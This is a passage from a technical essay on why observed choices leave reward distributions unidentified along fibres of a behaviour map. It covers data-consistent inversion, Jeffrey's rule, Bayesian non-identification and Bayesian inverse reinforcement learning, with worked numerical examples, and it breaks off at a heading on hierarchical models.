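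A fibre creates no ambiguity if nobody's reward lies in it. In the example with four types, if nobody had y = 0, everyone would be either (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the data would determine both shares, even though the map sends both (0, 0) and (1, 1) to y = 0.

### What choices between two goods leave open

In the original example every fibre is a line, so there are infinitely many solutions. We can construct one from any distribution for θ1. For each person, we draw y from the observed distribution, draw θ1 independently of y, and set θ2 = θ1 − y. Then θ1 − θ2 is always y, so its distribution matches the observed one exactly. Marcy and Morrison (2022), in *"Stochastic Inverse Problems" and Changes-of-Variables*, call these "intuitive solutions". Their general method for a problem with k more parameters than outputs is to draw the outputs, independently draw k parameters, and solve for the rest.

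The table gives some solutions of this kind and two others, in which θ1 depends on y.

| θ1 | θ2 | Share of people with θ1 above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 7 for everyone | 7 − y | 100% |
| −7 for everyone | −7 − y | 0% |
| Normal with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of y | θ1 − y | 50% |
| Equal to y | 0 for everyone | 84% |
| Normal with mean 1 and variance ½ | Normal with mean 0 and variance ½, independent of θ1 | 92% |

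The data therefore do not restrict the distribution of θ1 alone or, by the same argument, that of θ2 alone, but they do restrict the two together. If the averages exist, the average of θ1 must be 1 higher than the average of θ2. The standard deviations can differ by at most 1, because the standard deviation of the difference is 1.

Marcy and Morrison point out that, oddly, the output in their intuitive solutions is independent of the leftover parameters. Here this means that people who value good 1 highly are no more likely than anyone else to prefer it to good 2. That would be strange for most goods, but it is consistent with the data. In the general solution, the distribution of θ1 may depend on y in any way. Marcy and Morrison show that, for smooth maps, choosing such a conditional distribution is enough to determine a solution that has a density.

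The recipe also works for populations of soft-optimal agents. A policy does not determine the value function V, so for any observed distribution of policies, we can draw V from any distribution, independently of the policy, and get a distribution of rewards that fits. Suppose everyone in a population follows the uniform policy of the two-state example. They might all have V = (0, 0), or half might have V = (0, 0) and half V = (10, 0). When the switch in state 1 breaks, people in the first population will still press it half the time in that state, while people in the second will press it about 75% of the time on average.

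A perfect match to the observed distribution is therefore no evidence about how probability is spread along each fibre. Uy and Grigoriu (2019), in *Specification of additional information for solving stochastic inverse problems*, show how far off a solution can be with an example in which y = θ1θ2 and the two parameters are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They kept the true distribution of y but assumed that θ is spread evenly by length along each curve of constant y. Each quarter of the unit square contains 25% of the true probability, but their reconstruction put 18% in the quarter where both parameters are below ½ and 29% in each of the two quarters where only one is.

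### Why counting dimensions is not enough

Infinitely many solutions can exist even when there are as many outputs as parameters. Suppose θ is how many degrees warmer than 20 °C a person likes a room to be, with negative values for people who like it cooler. The researcher learns only how much each person would pay to leave a room kept at 20 °C, which is y = θ². She has one output for one parameter, but every positive y has two points on its fibre, √y and −√y, so she can tell from the payment how uncomfortable a person is but not whether they are too hot or too cold.

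Suppose that for every t between 0 and 1, the share of people with y at most t is √t. We would see this if θ were uniform between 0 and 1, so that everyone wants more heat, but also if θ were uniform between −1 and 0, or between −1 and 1. More generally, θ can have a constant density of w between 0 and 1 and 1 − w between −1 and 0, for any w from 0 to 1. The weight w can even vary with y, because the distribution of y doesn't constrain the split on each fibre.

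Marcy and Morrison prove that a smooth map between spaces of equal dimension has infinitely many solutions whenever each output comes from the same number m > 1 of parameter values, an observation they had not found in the earlier literature. Their remark that the choice of prior does not affect the solution when the dimensions are equal is true only if the map is one-to-one. For example, a uniform prior between 0 and 1 and one between −1 and 1 both predict the observed payments perfectly, so the data give no reason to change either, but only the second implies that some people want a cooler room.

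Bergstrom and colleagues note that the solution may not be unique even when there are more outputs than parameters. For example, observing both θ² and θ⁴ gives two outputs for one parameter, but θ and −θ still produce the same values. By contrast, the map θ⁵ that Pilosov and colleagues used is one-to-one, so it has a unique solution.

### From contour maps to data-consistent inversion

Marcy and Morrison trace this problem to a 2011 paper by Breidt, Butler and Estep, who called it an inverse sensitivity problem and gave an algorithm for models with a single output. A sequel extended the method to several outputs and applied the disintegration theorem. Others used the approach to study storm surges and groundwater pollution, where they inferred eight parameters from measurements at seven wells.

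In its simplest form, the algorithm in Butler and colleagues' 2014 paper draws many points uniformly from the parameter space, computes the output for each and sorts the outputs into bins. It then divides the observed probability of each bin equally among the points whose outputs fall in that bin. The observations determine each bin's total probability, but the equal division within a bin is the assumption about the fibres. Butler and colleagues describe it as a non-preferential weighting that users can replace with another.

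In 2017 Butler and colleagues took the conditional distributions from a prior instead, and called the method consistent Bayesian inference. It is now called data-consistent inversion. Marcy and Morrison welcome the change because a second update on the same output erases the first, whereas ordinary Bayesian inference would combine the two. Jiang, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Data-Consistent Inversion with Multiple Push-forward Constraints*, extend the method to several sets of outputs that have not been measured together, where one distribution over θ has to reproduce each set separately. They also point out that any solution can be reached from a suitable prior. If a researcher uses a solution as the prior, it already predicts the data perfectly, so the update leaves it unchanged.

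Much of the work in this field aims for a distribution consistent with the observed outputs. Uy and Grigoriu instead want the true distribution, because they intend to predict quantities they haven't observed. They argue that finding it requires further information about θ, such as its moments or the family its distribution belongs to.

### The same split in the theory of neural networks

Machine learning has a similar problem, because many settings of a neural network's parameters make it compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of parameters but none of the network's outputs. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour map from parameters to input–output behaviour. It uses the disintegration theorem to split a distribution over parameters into a distribution over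 behaviours and, for each behaviour, a distribution over the parameter settings that produce it (the "realisations" on that behaviour's fibre).

They apply this to PAC-Bayes theory, which gives upper bounds on the errors that a trained model will make on new data. The theory treats the result of training as a distribution P over parameter settings and compares it with a distribution P⁰ chosen before training. The bound becomes weaker as the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P⁰) grows, a quantity that is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The split gives

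KL(P‖P⁰) = KL(P_Q‖P⁰_Q) + E[KL(P_y‖P⁰_y)],

where P_Q and P⁰_Q are the distributions over behaviours, and the expectation averages over behaviours drawn from P_Q. The first term measures how far training has changed the distribution of behaviour, and the second measures how far it has changed the distributions along the fibres.

The second term can be large. A layer of ten hidden units has 10! (about 3.6 million) equivalent orderings. If P⁰ gives them equal probability but training settles on one, the second term is about log(10!), or 15, even though the ordering doesn't affect any prediction. Honavar and colleagues therefore state the bound with the first term alone. They acknowledge that the split follows from a standard identity and that the bound is the classical one applied to behaviours.

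Dropping the second term is safe in their setting because all networks on the same fibre also make the same predictions on new data. But rewards on the same fibre can lead to different behaviour in a new environment.

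## How does a prior select one of the fitting distributions?

Data-consistent inversion uses a prior to select one of the many reward distributions that fit the data, and it needs only one short formula.

### Reweighting the prior

In the example with four types of people, 20% had y = −1, 50% had y = 0 and 30% had y = 1. Suppose the researcher's prior gives 40% to type (0, 0), 10% to type (1, 1) and 25% to each of the other two, so that it predicts shares of 25%, 50% and 25%. Only 20% of people had y = −1, compared with the predicted 25%, so she multiplies the probability of type (0, 1) by 20/25. She multiplies that of type (1, 0) by 30/25 and leaves the other two alone, because their combined share is 50% in both the prior and the data. She ends up with 20% for (0, 1), 40% for (0, 0), 10% for (1, 1) and 30% for (1, 0). This distribution fits the data exactly, and 40% of people in it have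 θ1 = 1. If the prior had given 10% to (0, 0) and 40% to (1, 1), that share would have been 70%.

Butler and colleagues state the rule for densities:

p\*(θ) = p⁰(θ) × p_obs(Q(θ)) / p_pred(Q(θ)).

Here p⁰ is the density of the prior P⁰, p_obs is the observed density of behaviour, and p_pred is the density of behaviour that the prior predicts. The updated distribution P\* has density p\*.

To see that P\* fits the data, write r(y) = p_obs(y)/p_pred(y) and take any set B of behaviours. Then

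P\*(Q⁻¹(B)) = ∫_{Q⁻¹(B)} r(Q(θ)) p⁰(θ) dθ = ∫_B r(y) p_pred(y) dy = ∫_B p_obs(y) dy = P_obs(B).

The second step works because r(Q(θ)) depends on θ only through the behaviour Q(θ), and Q(θ) has density p_pred when θ follows the prior. If B contains every behaviour, the result is 1, so the formula needs no normalising constant.

The ratio r has the same value at every point of a fibre, as Bergstrom and colleagues emphasise. The update can therefore make a whole fibre more or less likely, but it can't favour one point on the fibre over another. The disintegration theorem makes this precise. Split the prior into its predicted distribution P_pred and its conditional distributions P⁰_y. For any set A of reward parameters,

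P\*(A) = ∫ r(y) P⁰_y(A) dP_pred(y) = ∫ P⁰_y(A) dP_obs(y).

So the update replaces the prior's distribution over fibres with the observed one and keeps the prior's conditional distribution on each fibre.

### Three priors and one set of choices

The original running example has a closed form if the prior makes θ1 and θ2 independent normals with mean 0 and variances a and b. The predicted distribution of y = θ1 − θ2 is then normal with mean 0 and variance a + b. Among people with a given y, the prior makes θ1 normal with mean ky and variance kb, where k = a/(a + b). The update keeps this conditional distribution but gives y its observed mean and variance, which are both 1. The updated θ1 is therefore normal with mean k and variance k² + kb, and the share of people with θ1 above zero is

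Φ(k / √(k² + kb)).

| Prior variances of θ1 and θ2 | Predicted variance of y | Updated mean of θ1 | Updated mean of θ2 | Share with θ1 above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 72% |
| 1 and 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 84% |
| 0.01 and 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 54% |

All three updated distributions reproduce the observed choices exactly, but they differ in how much people value each good on average. The people in the data prefer good 1 to good 2 by 1 unit on average. Under a prior with variances of 1 and 0.01, people differ a lot in how much they value good 1 and hardly at all in how much they value good 2, so after the update nearly the whole preference comes from liking good 1. With the variances swapped, it comes from disliking good 2. A planner withdrawing good 2 would expect 84% of people to take good 1 over nothing in the first case and 54% in the second.

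We can't choose between the priors behind the 84% and the 54% by comparing how well they predicted the choices before the update. Both predict exactly the same distribution of y, normal with mean 0 and variance 1.01, so no data on y could favour one over the other.

### Jeffrey's rule and its condition

Philosophers know this update as Jeffrey's rule of conditioning. Richard Jeffrey introduced it in 1957 for evidence that changes some probabilities without making anything certain. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, illustrate it with four suspects in a theft, each equally likely to be guilty. New evidence makes it 80% likely that the thief is left-handed, and two of the suspects are left-handed. If the evidence has no other effect, each left-handed suspect now has a probability of 40% and each of the others 10%. In general, if E₁, E₂ and so on divide up the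 possibilities and evidence changes their probabilities from P(Eᵢ) to P\*(Eᵢ), the rule gives

P\*(A) = Σ P(A | Eᵢ) P\*(Eᵢ).

If the groups Eᵢ are the fibres and their new probabilities come from the observed distribution of behaviour, the sum becomes the integral of P⁰_y(A) with respect to P_obs, which is the data-consistent update.

The rule is valid only if the evidence leaves the probabilities within each group unchanged, so that P\*(A | Eᵢ) = P(A | Eᵢ). Diaconis and Zabell stress that a person has to judge whether this condition holds, and that mathematics can't settle it.

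The condition could easily fail in the running example. Suppose the researcher starts with variances of 1 and 1 and learns that y averages 1 instead of 0. She may conclude that good 1 is better than she had thought, perhaps because its maker has improved it. If so, she should also raise her estimate of θ1 among people with any given y, but the update never does this. She might settle on independent normals with means of 1 and 0 and variances of ½, which also fit the data. The average θ1 among people with y = 1 is then 1, compared with ½ under the update, and the overall share with θ1 above zero is 92%, compared with 72%.

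She may also have been sure that the two values are independent but unsure how much each varies. The update contradicts this too, giving θ1 and θ2 a correlation of ⅓, because y varies less than the prior predicted and the prior's conditional distributions leave no other way to account for that.

The update fits exactly because Q assigns a single behaviour to each θ. If θ only makes some behaviours likelier than others, one application of Jeffrey's rule generally falls short. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, considers a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. The probability of disease is about 15% after a positive result and 0.1% after a negative one. If a doctor reads the result in poor light and is only 80% sure that it is positive, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about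 12%. (Multiplying in the same uncertain reading as ordinary Bayesian evidence gives 3%.)

We can apply the same arithmetic to a population in which 80% of people test positive. Before the update, the predicted share of positive tests is about 6%. After the update, which puts the share of ill people at 12%, the prediction rises only to about 15%, still far from 80%. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, give a short proof that the update reduces the divergence between observations and predictions. Repeating the update here moves the estimate towards 88%, the share of ill people at which 80% of tests would be positive. A researcher who sees one noisy choice per person, rather than each person's whole policy, is in the same position.

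### The consistent distribution closest to the prior

The update can also be derived without judging whether Jeffrey's condition holds, by looking for the consistent distribution that differs least from the prior. For any consistent distribution P, the chain rule that split the Kullback–Leibler divergence (or relative entropy) for neural networks gives

KL(P‖P⁰) = KL(P_obs‖P_pred) + E[KL(P_y‖P⁰_y)],

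where the expectation averages over the observed behaviours. The first term is the same for every consistent P. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if P has the prior's conditional distribution on almost every observed fibre. So if the first term is finite, the update is the unique consistent distribution with the smallest divergence from the prior.

That smallest divergence measures only how badly the prior predicted behaviour. Butler and colleagues tested a uniform prior and one with a lopsided beta distribution on a system of equations that turned two parameters into one output. Both updates matched the observed output well, with a divergence of about 1.13 for the uniform prior and 0.44 for the beta prior. But the smaller divergence is no evidence that the beta prior had the better distribution along the fibres, since neither update changes that part of the prior.

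Jiang and colleagues prove that the same update minimises every φ-divergence from the prior, not just relative entropy. These divergences compare the two densities point by point, and by Jensen's inequality, uneven reweighting within a fibre never reduces the total. The update also minimises the relative entropy with the two distributions swapped, if the prior and the updated distribution assign zero probability to the same events.

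Jiang and colleagues use this result to fit several separately measured outputs. They update on the first output, use the updated distribution as the prior for the second, and repeatedly cycle through the outputs in this way. Each update may spoil the fit to the other outputs, but under mild conditions the process converges to the distribution closest to the original prior, in relative entropy, among those that fit every output.

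Other measures of closeness select other distributions. For the prior with variances of 1 and 0.01, we can measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the squared distance that probability has to move. We then get the closest distribution that fits the data by moving every θ straight across the fibres, which changes θ1 and θ2 by equal amounts in opposite directions. Each good accounts for half of the average preference in this distribution, and 69% of people have θ1 above zero, compared with 84% under the update. Li and colleagues study a rule that minimises the average of θ1² + θ2². This is equivalent to choosing the consistent distribution closest, in Wasserstein distance, to one in which everyone has θ = (0, 0).

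Diaconis and Zabell call the search for the closest distribution "mechanical updating" because it skips the question of whether the evidence should change anything within the groups. They give an example with two overlapping groupings in which two standard measures of closeness select different distributions, and they advise caution about any claim that minimising relative entropy is the only correct way to revise probabilities. Even if we agree on the measure, staying close to the prior is desirable only to the extent that we had reason to trust the prior.

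### Drawing a sample from the update

Most behaviour maps have no closed form like the one above, but the researcher only needs to be able to compute Q(θ) for a given θ. The steps below follow the method of Butler and colleagues, with a check in step 4 that later papers recommend.

1. Draw a large number of reward parameters from the prior, say 10,000.
2. Compute the behaviour Q(θ) for each draw.
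3. Estimate the predicted density from these behaviours, for example with a smoothed histogram.
4. Compute the ratio r = p_obs(Q(θ))/p_pred(Q(θ)) for each draw, and check that the ratios average about 1.
5. Find the largest ratio, M.
6. Keep each draw with probability r/M and discard the rest.

The draws that remain are a sample from the updated distribution. The researcher never has to work out what the fibres look like.

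In the running example with prior variances of 1 and 1, the ratio is largest at y = 2, where it is about 2.33. The procedure therefore keeps about 43% of the draws (1/2.33), and about 72% of those have θ1 above zero. Butler and colleagues also tried a much larger problem, in which 100 parameters describe how easily fluid flows through different parts of a porous material and the only output is a pressure reading. They kept 2,781 of 10,000 draws. Each fibre in that problem has about 99 dimensions, and the prior alone determines how the draws are distributed along them.

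Errors in the estimated predicted density carry over to the update, but they are multiplied by at most C if the observed density is never more than C times the estimated predicted density. The error in a standard density estimate depends on the number of outputs, but it shrinks at the same rate whatever the number of parameters. The researcher may also have to approximate Q, for example with a simplified simulation. Butler and colleagues proved in 2018 that, under suitable conditions, the updated density converges to the correct one as the approximation improves.

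### The prior must predict what people do

The formula divides by the predicted density, so the prior must not rule out anything that people do. Suppose the researcher's prior makes θ1 and θ2 independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Under this prior, y always lies between −1 and 1, but 52% of the people in the running example have a y outside that range. No reweighting of the prior can account for them. The updated density adds up to only 48%, so it isn't a probability distribution.

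The average ratio in step 4 detects this, because it estimates the share of the observed probability that lies on behaviour that is possible under the prior. In Bergstrom and colleagues' example of metal rods, the average was 1.0064 for an observed distribution that the prior could predict and 0.5118 for one that it couldn't. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers often accept an average within 0.1 of 1. All three priors in the table above have an expected ratio of exactly 1, so we can't use this check to choose among their answers.

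The formula defines a distribution as long as every set of behaviours with positive observed probability also has positive predicted probability. Step 6 requires a stronger condition, that p_obs is at most M times p_pred everywhere for some finite M. Diaconis and Zabell proved that, for a countable set of possibilities, a new distribution can arise from an old one by ordinary conditioning on some event in a larger space if and only if a bound of this kind holds. In the sampling method, that event is that a draw survives.

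The stronger condition can fail when the prior is too narrow. *Variational Data-Consistent Assimilation* (Spence, Butler and Dawson, 2025) gives a cautious rule for normal distributions: the predicted distribution's smallest variance in any direction should exceed the observed distribution's largest. In the running example, the predicted variance should therefore be above 1. With prior variances of ½ and ½, the predicted variance is exactly 1 and the ratio is exp(y − ½), which has no upper limit. The formula still defines a consistent distribution, with a share of 76%, but no M is large enough for exact sampling.

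Satisfying the condition narrowly helps little. With prior variances of 1 and 0.01, the predicted variance is 1.01, so a bound exists, but the ratio reaches about 5 × 10²¹ at y = 101. A sampler that used this bound would discard practically every draw. If the researcher instead used the largest ratio among 10,000 draws, which is around 25, she would keep about 4% of them and slightly underrepresent people with extreme values of y. She could also keep every draw and weight it by its ratio.

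### Two stability theorems

Observed distributions and priors are never exactly right, so it matters how much the update changes when they do. Butler and colleagues answer this with two theorems about total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. (They use twice this number, which doesn't affect the theorems.)

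The first theorem is about two updates that start from the same prior but use different observed distributions. The updates have the same conditional distribution on each fibre, so they differ only in how much probability each fibre receives. The distance between the updates therefore equals the distance between the observed distributions. If the researcher's estimate of the distribution of y is within 0.03 of the truth, the error changes each share in the update by at most 3 percentage points.

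The second theorem keeps the observed distribution fixed and changes the prior from P⁰ to another prior P¹. The updates now give each fibre the same probability and differ only along the fibres. The distance between them is

∫ d(P⁰_y, P¹_y) dP_obs(y),

where d is the total variation distance. So if the priors' conditional distributions are within ε of each other on almost every observed fibre, the updates are within ε too. For example, take the prior with variances of 1 and 1 and raise the means of both θ1 and θ2 from 0 to 0.1. This moves the conditional distribution on every fibre by a distance of about 0.056, so no share can change by more than 5.6 percentage points. The share of people with θ1 above zero rises from 72% to 76%.

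The second theorem guarantees that a small change to the prior has a small effect, but reasonable priors can still be far apart. For example, the priors with variances of (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) lead to updates at a distance of about 0.92, almost the maximum. We could move from the first prior to the second in a thousand tiny steps that each barely change the update, and every distribution along the way would fit the choices perfectly. Over all those steps, the share with θ1 above zero would fall from 84% to 54%.

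If we put the true distribution of rewards in place of P¹, the update leaves it unchanged, as it does any consistent distribution. The integral then equals the error of the researcher's update, which is the average distance between her conditional distributions and the true ones. This error is small only if her prior was already nearly right along the fibres.

Changing the prior mean shows how large the error can be. If the researcher raises the prior means of both goods from 0 to 3 and keeps both variances at 1, the predicted distribution of y stays the same, and the fit after the update is still perfect. But the estimated share of people with θ1 above zero rises from 72% to more than 99.9%. If she lowers both means to −3 instead, the share falls to 0.2%.

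## Does more data remove the influence of the prior?

Changing the prior can move an estimate from 0.2% to more than 99.9%, and collecting more data only partly solves this problem. In most statistical problems, the prior matters less as observations accumulate. Here, more data on y show more precisely which fibre a person is on, but they never change the prior's distribution along that fibre.

### Why a prior usually fades

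Suppose the researcher measures Anna's y, which is exactly 1, and each reading has a random error with variance 1. Her prior for y is normal with mean m and variance v. After n readings that average 1, Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior for y with

mean (m/v + n) / (1/v + n) and variance 1 / (1/v + n).

The prior therefore has the same weight as 1/v readings, however many the researcher takes. If v = 2, it has the weight of half a reading, and two researchers who start with prior means of 0 and 10 will have posterior means 0.48 apart after 10 readings and 0.0005 apart after 10,000. The prior's influence also shrinks with more data in most models with a fixed number of parameters, as long as the parameter is identified and the prior doesn't rule out its true value.

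### Why the prior along a fibre stays

The likelihood is the probability of the data x given θ. All reward parameters on one fibre produce the same behaviour, so the likelihood depends on θ only through Q(θ), and we can write it as ℓ(x | Q(θ)). Now take the fibre for a given y, where the prior has the conditional distribution P⁰_y. If θ is on this fibre, the posterior probability that it lies in a set A is

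P(A | x, y) = ∫_A ℓ(x | y) dP⁰_y(θ) / ∫ ℓ(x | y) dP⁰_y(θ) = P⁰_y(A).

The likelihood has the same value everywhere on the fibre, so it comes out of both integrals and cancels. This is true for any number of observations. Averaging over the fibres gives the whole posterior,

P(A | x) = ∫ P⁰_y(A) dP(y | x).

As the readings accumulate, P(y | x) concentrates on Anna's true y. Her θ1 then has the distribution the prior gave it on the line for that y. The table shows this with both prior variances equal to 1.

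| Readings of Anna's y | Standard deviation of y | Standard deviation of θ1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

With unlimited readings, the researcher would put the chance that Anna's θ1 is positive at 76%. Prior variances of 1 and 0.01 would instead make the researcher practically certain that it is positive, and variances of 0.01 and 1 would bring the chance down to 54%.

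### How beliefs about θ1 change anyway

The researcher's belief about θ1 still changed. Its standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.71 and its mean rose from 0 to ½, because the prior makes θ1 and y dependent. If θ1 and θ2 are independent and equally uncertain under the prior, a high y is equally strong evidence that θ1 is high and that θ2 is low.

A different prior could make θ1 and y independent, with variances of 1 and 2, and set θ2 = θ1 − y. This prior predicts exactly the same readings, but under it no number of readings would change the belief about θ1.

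Poirier (1998) wrote in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that there is "no Bayesian free lunch" in such cases. A Bayesian can always analyse an unidentified model with a proper prior, meaning one whose total probability is 1, but some quantities will have the same distribution after seeing the data as before. The prior also determines which quantities these are. With prior variances of 1 and 1, Anna's θ1 + θ2 is one of them, because it is independent of θ1 − θ2. With variances of 1 and 0.01, the data change the belief about θ1 + θ2 but not the belief about 0.01θ1 + θ2.

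Poirier also warned that an improper prior may lead to an improper posterior. For example, a flat prior over the whole plane gives equal weight to every point on Anna's line, and since the line is infinitely long, the weights can't add up to 1. *Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter in the guide to Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian computation, recommends proper priors for this kind of problem. Such priors make the computation possible but leave the parameters unidentified.

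This matters because economists who fit models of a whole economy often judge whether a parameter is identified by comparing its posterior with its prior. Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2013) show in *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models* that the two can differ even when the parameter isn't identified. This can happen even if the priors on the parameters are independent, as they are for Anna's θ1 and θ2.

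One check that Koop and colleagues propose instead, following a suggestion by Poirier, compares the parameter's posterior with its conditional prior given the other parameters, averaged over the posterior for those parameters. If we describe Anna by θ1 and y, the two are identical, so the distribution of θ1 changed only because the researcher learned about y. Koop and colleagues also show that identified and unidentified parameters update at different rates as data accumulate. In the table, increasing the number of readings from 100 to 10,000 makes the standard deviation of y ten times smaller but barely changes that of θ1.

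### Revisable and unrevisable parts of a prior

Kitagawa (2011), in *Inference and decision for set identified parameters*, called the distribution over behaviours the revisable part of such a prior, and the conditional distribution on each fibre the unrevisable part. Building on this split, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, accept the ordinary posterior if the researcher can justify the unrevisable part. If she can't, they prefer to consider every possible unrevisable part at once, which *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes as the typical assumption in this branch of econometrics.

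The part of the prior that data cannot revise can largely determine the results in practice. Giacomini and Kitagawa examined a standard model of how monetary policy affects the economy. When they restricted only the signs of certain effects, the ordinary Bayesian results depended largely on the choice of this part of the prior. Setting some effects to zero as well made the results less sensitive to it.

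A reader may not notice this, because the results can look very precise. In the example with four types of people, the share with θ1 = 1 is 0.3 + 0.5s, where s is the unknown fraction of the middle group that values both goods. All values from 30% to 80%, called the identified set, fit the data. Suppose the researcher uses a Dirichlet prior for the shares of the four types, with the same parameter α for each. If α = 1, all combinations of shares are equally likely, and a larger α favours more equal shares. Under this prior, s has a Beta(α, α) distribution and is independent of everything the data reveal, so more data never change its distribution. With data from an unlimited number of people, the researcher would report these intervals.

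| α | Central 95% credible interval for the share with θ1 = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% to 79% |
| 2 | 35% to 75% |
| 10 | 44% to 66% |

All three lie strictly inside the identified set. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed more generally that, in large samples, the Bayesian set of most probable values leaves out parts of the estimated identified set, while a frequentist confidence set extends beyond its ends. The frequentist set is wider because it has to contain the true value in, say, 95% of samples, even if that value is at one end of the identified set. With 1,000 people, it would run from about 28% to 82%.

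The Bayesian interval isn't a mistake if the researcher believes her prior. But if nobody in the middle group values either good, the true share is 30%, and all three intervals miss it however many people she studies. Someone who reads "44% to 66%" in a study of a million people will probably assume that the interval is narrow because the sample is large, when it is narrow because of α.

### The dispute over Lindley's remark

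Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". *Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) reviews the argument that followed. Eberly and Carlin wrote in 2000 that identifiability is in some sense a non-issue for Bayesians, because proper priors guarantee proper posteriors and so every parameter can be well estimated. Joseph Kadane had argued in the 1970s that identification is a property of the likelihood and is therefore the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. San Martín and González conclude that all the learning in a Bayesian model concerns the smallest parameter that fully describes how the data arise, which is y in the running example.

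Lindley was right that the calculation works, and anyone who trusts the prior can use the result to make decisions. The claim that every parameter can be "well estimated" is harder to accept. *On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models* (1997) shows that the posterior estimate of an unidentified parameter can be worse than the prior estimate, even as the sample grows. With prior variances of 1 and 1, the estimate of Anna's θ1 moves from 0 towards ½. If her true θ1 is below ¼, this makes the estimate worse. Averaged over the prior, learning y reduces the expected squared error from 1 to ½, but that average is only as reliable as the prior.

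Andrew Gelman takes a position close to Lindley's. In *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, he treats identification as a matter of degree and suggests measuring it by how far the posterior is from the prior. One commenter objected that a model is usually called unidentified if two parameter values give the same distribution of data, a definition that doesn't involve the prior. Gelman eventually agreed that Bayesians shouldn't try to redefine the word.

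His proposed measure also has the flaw that Koop and colleagues describe, since it would count Anna's θ1 as partly identified. A later post, *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022), calls for quantitative tools to assess the role of the prior. That seems a better goal, and such a tool already exists for fibres. The researcher can change only the conditional distributions P⁰_y and see how much her answer changes.

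In some cases, a prior does make an unidentified parameter identified. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) finds such cases in models where the data reveal something infinitely detailed, such as a whole curve. Suppose that, under the prior, the curve is a continuous random walk whose typical step size, σ, is unknown. Given the curve, σ has no further effect on the data, so it is unidentified in the usual sense. But the curve contains infinitely many tiny steps, and their average size determines σ exactly. If the data revealed only five points on the curve, σ would remain uncertain.

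Florens and Simoni stress that this depends on the assumed link between σ and the curve, not on the prior for σ itself. In models with finitely many parameters, only a degenerate prior can identify an unidentified parameter, which they call completely artificial. Anna's θ1, for instance, becomes identified if the prior fixes θ2 at zero. Florens and Simoni still see practical reasons to work with unidentified models. In models with hidden variables, for example, sampling algorithms can explore the possibilities more efficiently without the extra restrictions needed for identification.

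### Ordinary and data-consistent answers compared

The data-consistent update also keeps the prior's distribution along each fibre but changes the revisable part differently. Butler and colleagues compare the two methods on the map Q(θ) = θᵖ, where p is odd and θ has a uniform prior between −1 and 1. The map is one-to-one, so each fibre is a single point and any difference between the methods must come from the revisable part.

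Suppose the researcher has one reading of 0.25, with a normal error of standard deviation 0.1. The ordinary posterior density is proportional to p⁰(θ) p_obs(Q(θ)), where p_obs is a normal density centred on 0.25 and cut off at −1 and 1. The data-consistent density is the same product divided by the predicted density, which is

p_pred(y) = |y|^(1/p − 1) / (2p).

For p = 1, the predicted density is ½ everywhere, so dividing by it changes nothing after rescaling, and the two methods agree exactly. For p = 5, the predicted density is about 13 times as high at y = 0.01 as at y = 0.25. The reading alone makes 0.01 about 6% as plausible as 0.25, but the ordinary method multiplies this by 13, making it about 74% as plausible. This multiplication produces the extra peak near zero that Pilosov and colleagues found. The data-consistent method removes the factor of 13 by dividing by the predicted density.

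Ordinary inference gradually reduces the influence of the revisable part of the prior as readings accumulate, while the data-consistent update removes that influence in one step. Neither changes the unrevisable part. In the running example with prior variances of 1 and 1, a single reading of y = 1 with error variance 1 gives a 66% chance that θ1 is positive under ordinary inference. The data-consistent update, applied to a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, gives 72%. The two methods weight the lines differently but use the same distribution along each one.

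### One agent: Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The cancellation applies directly to Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method. To get the likelihood of a candidate reward function, they compute the value of every action in every state and make the probability of each observed action proportional to exp(β × value), where β again measures reliability. The posterior has no simple formula, so they sample from it with a random walk through the space of reward functions.

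We can calculate the effect of the prior in the two-state example, using a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the researcher has watched for so long that she knows the policy is uniform. Her prior makes the four rewards independent normals with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The rewards on the fibre depend on V(1) and V(2), and the sum of their squares is

4(−0.693 + 0.05S)² + 1.81D²,

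where S = V(1) + V(2) and D = V(1) − V(2). The posterior for D is therefore normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ/√1.81, or about 0.74τ. The observations have left its spread exactly proportional to the prior's.

When the switch in state 1 breaks, the agent presses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9D)). If τ = 1, the researcher is 95% sure that this probability is between 21% and 79%, and she sees only a 0.1% chance that the agent will choose one of the two buttons more than 90% of the time. If τ = 10, she puts that chance at 74%. No further observation in the original environment would bring the two answers closer together. (A uniform prior over a limited range of rewards doesn't avoid the problem, because it also implies a particular distribution along each fibre.)

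Ramachandran and Amir recommended estimating the reward function by averaging over the posterior. Here the average is zero for all four rewards, whatever τ is. Using this average, we would predict that the agent will be indifferent after the switch breaks, but we would not see how uncertain that prediction is.

### Many agents: hierarchical models

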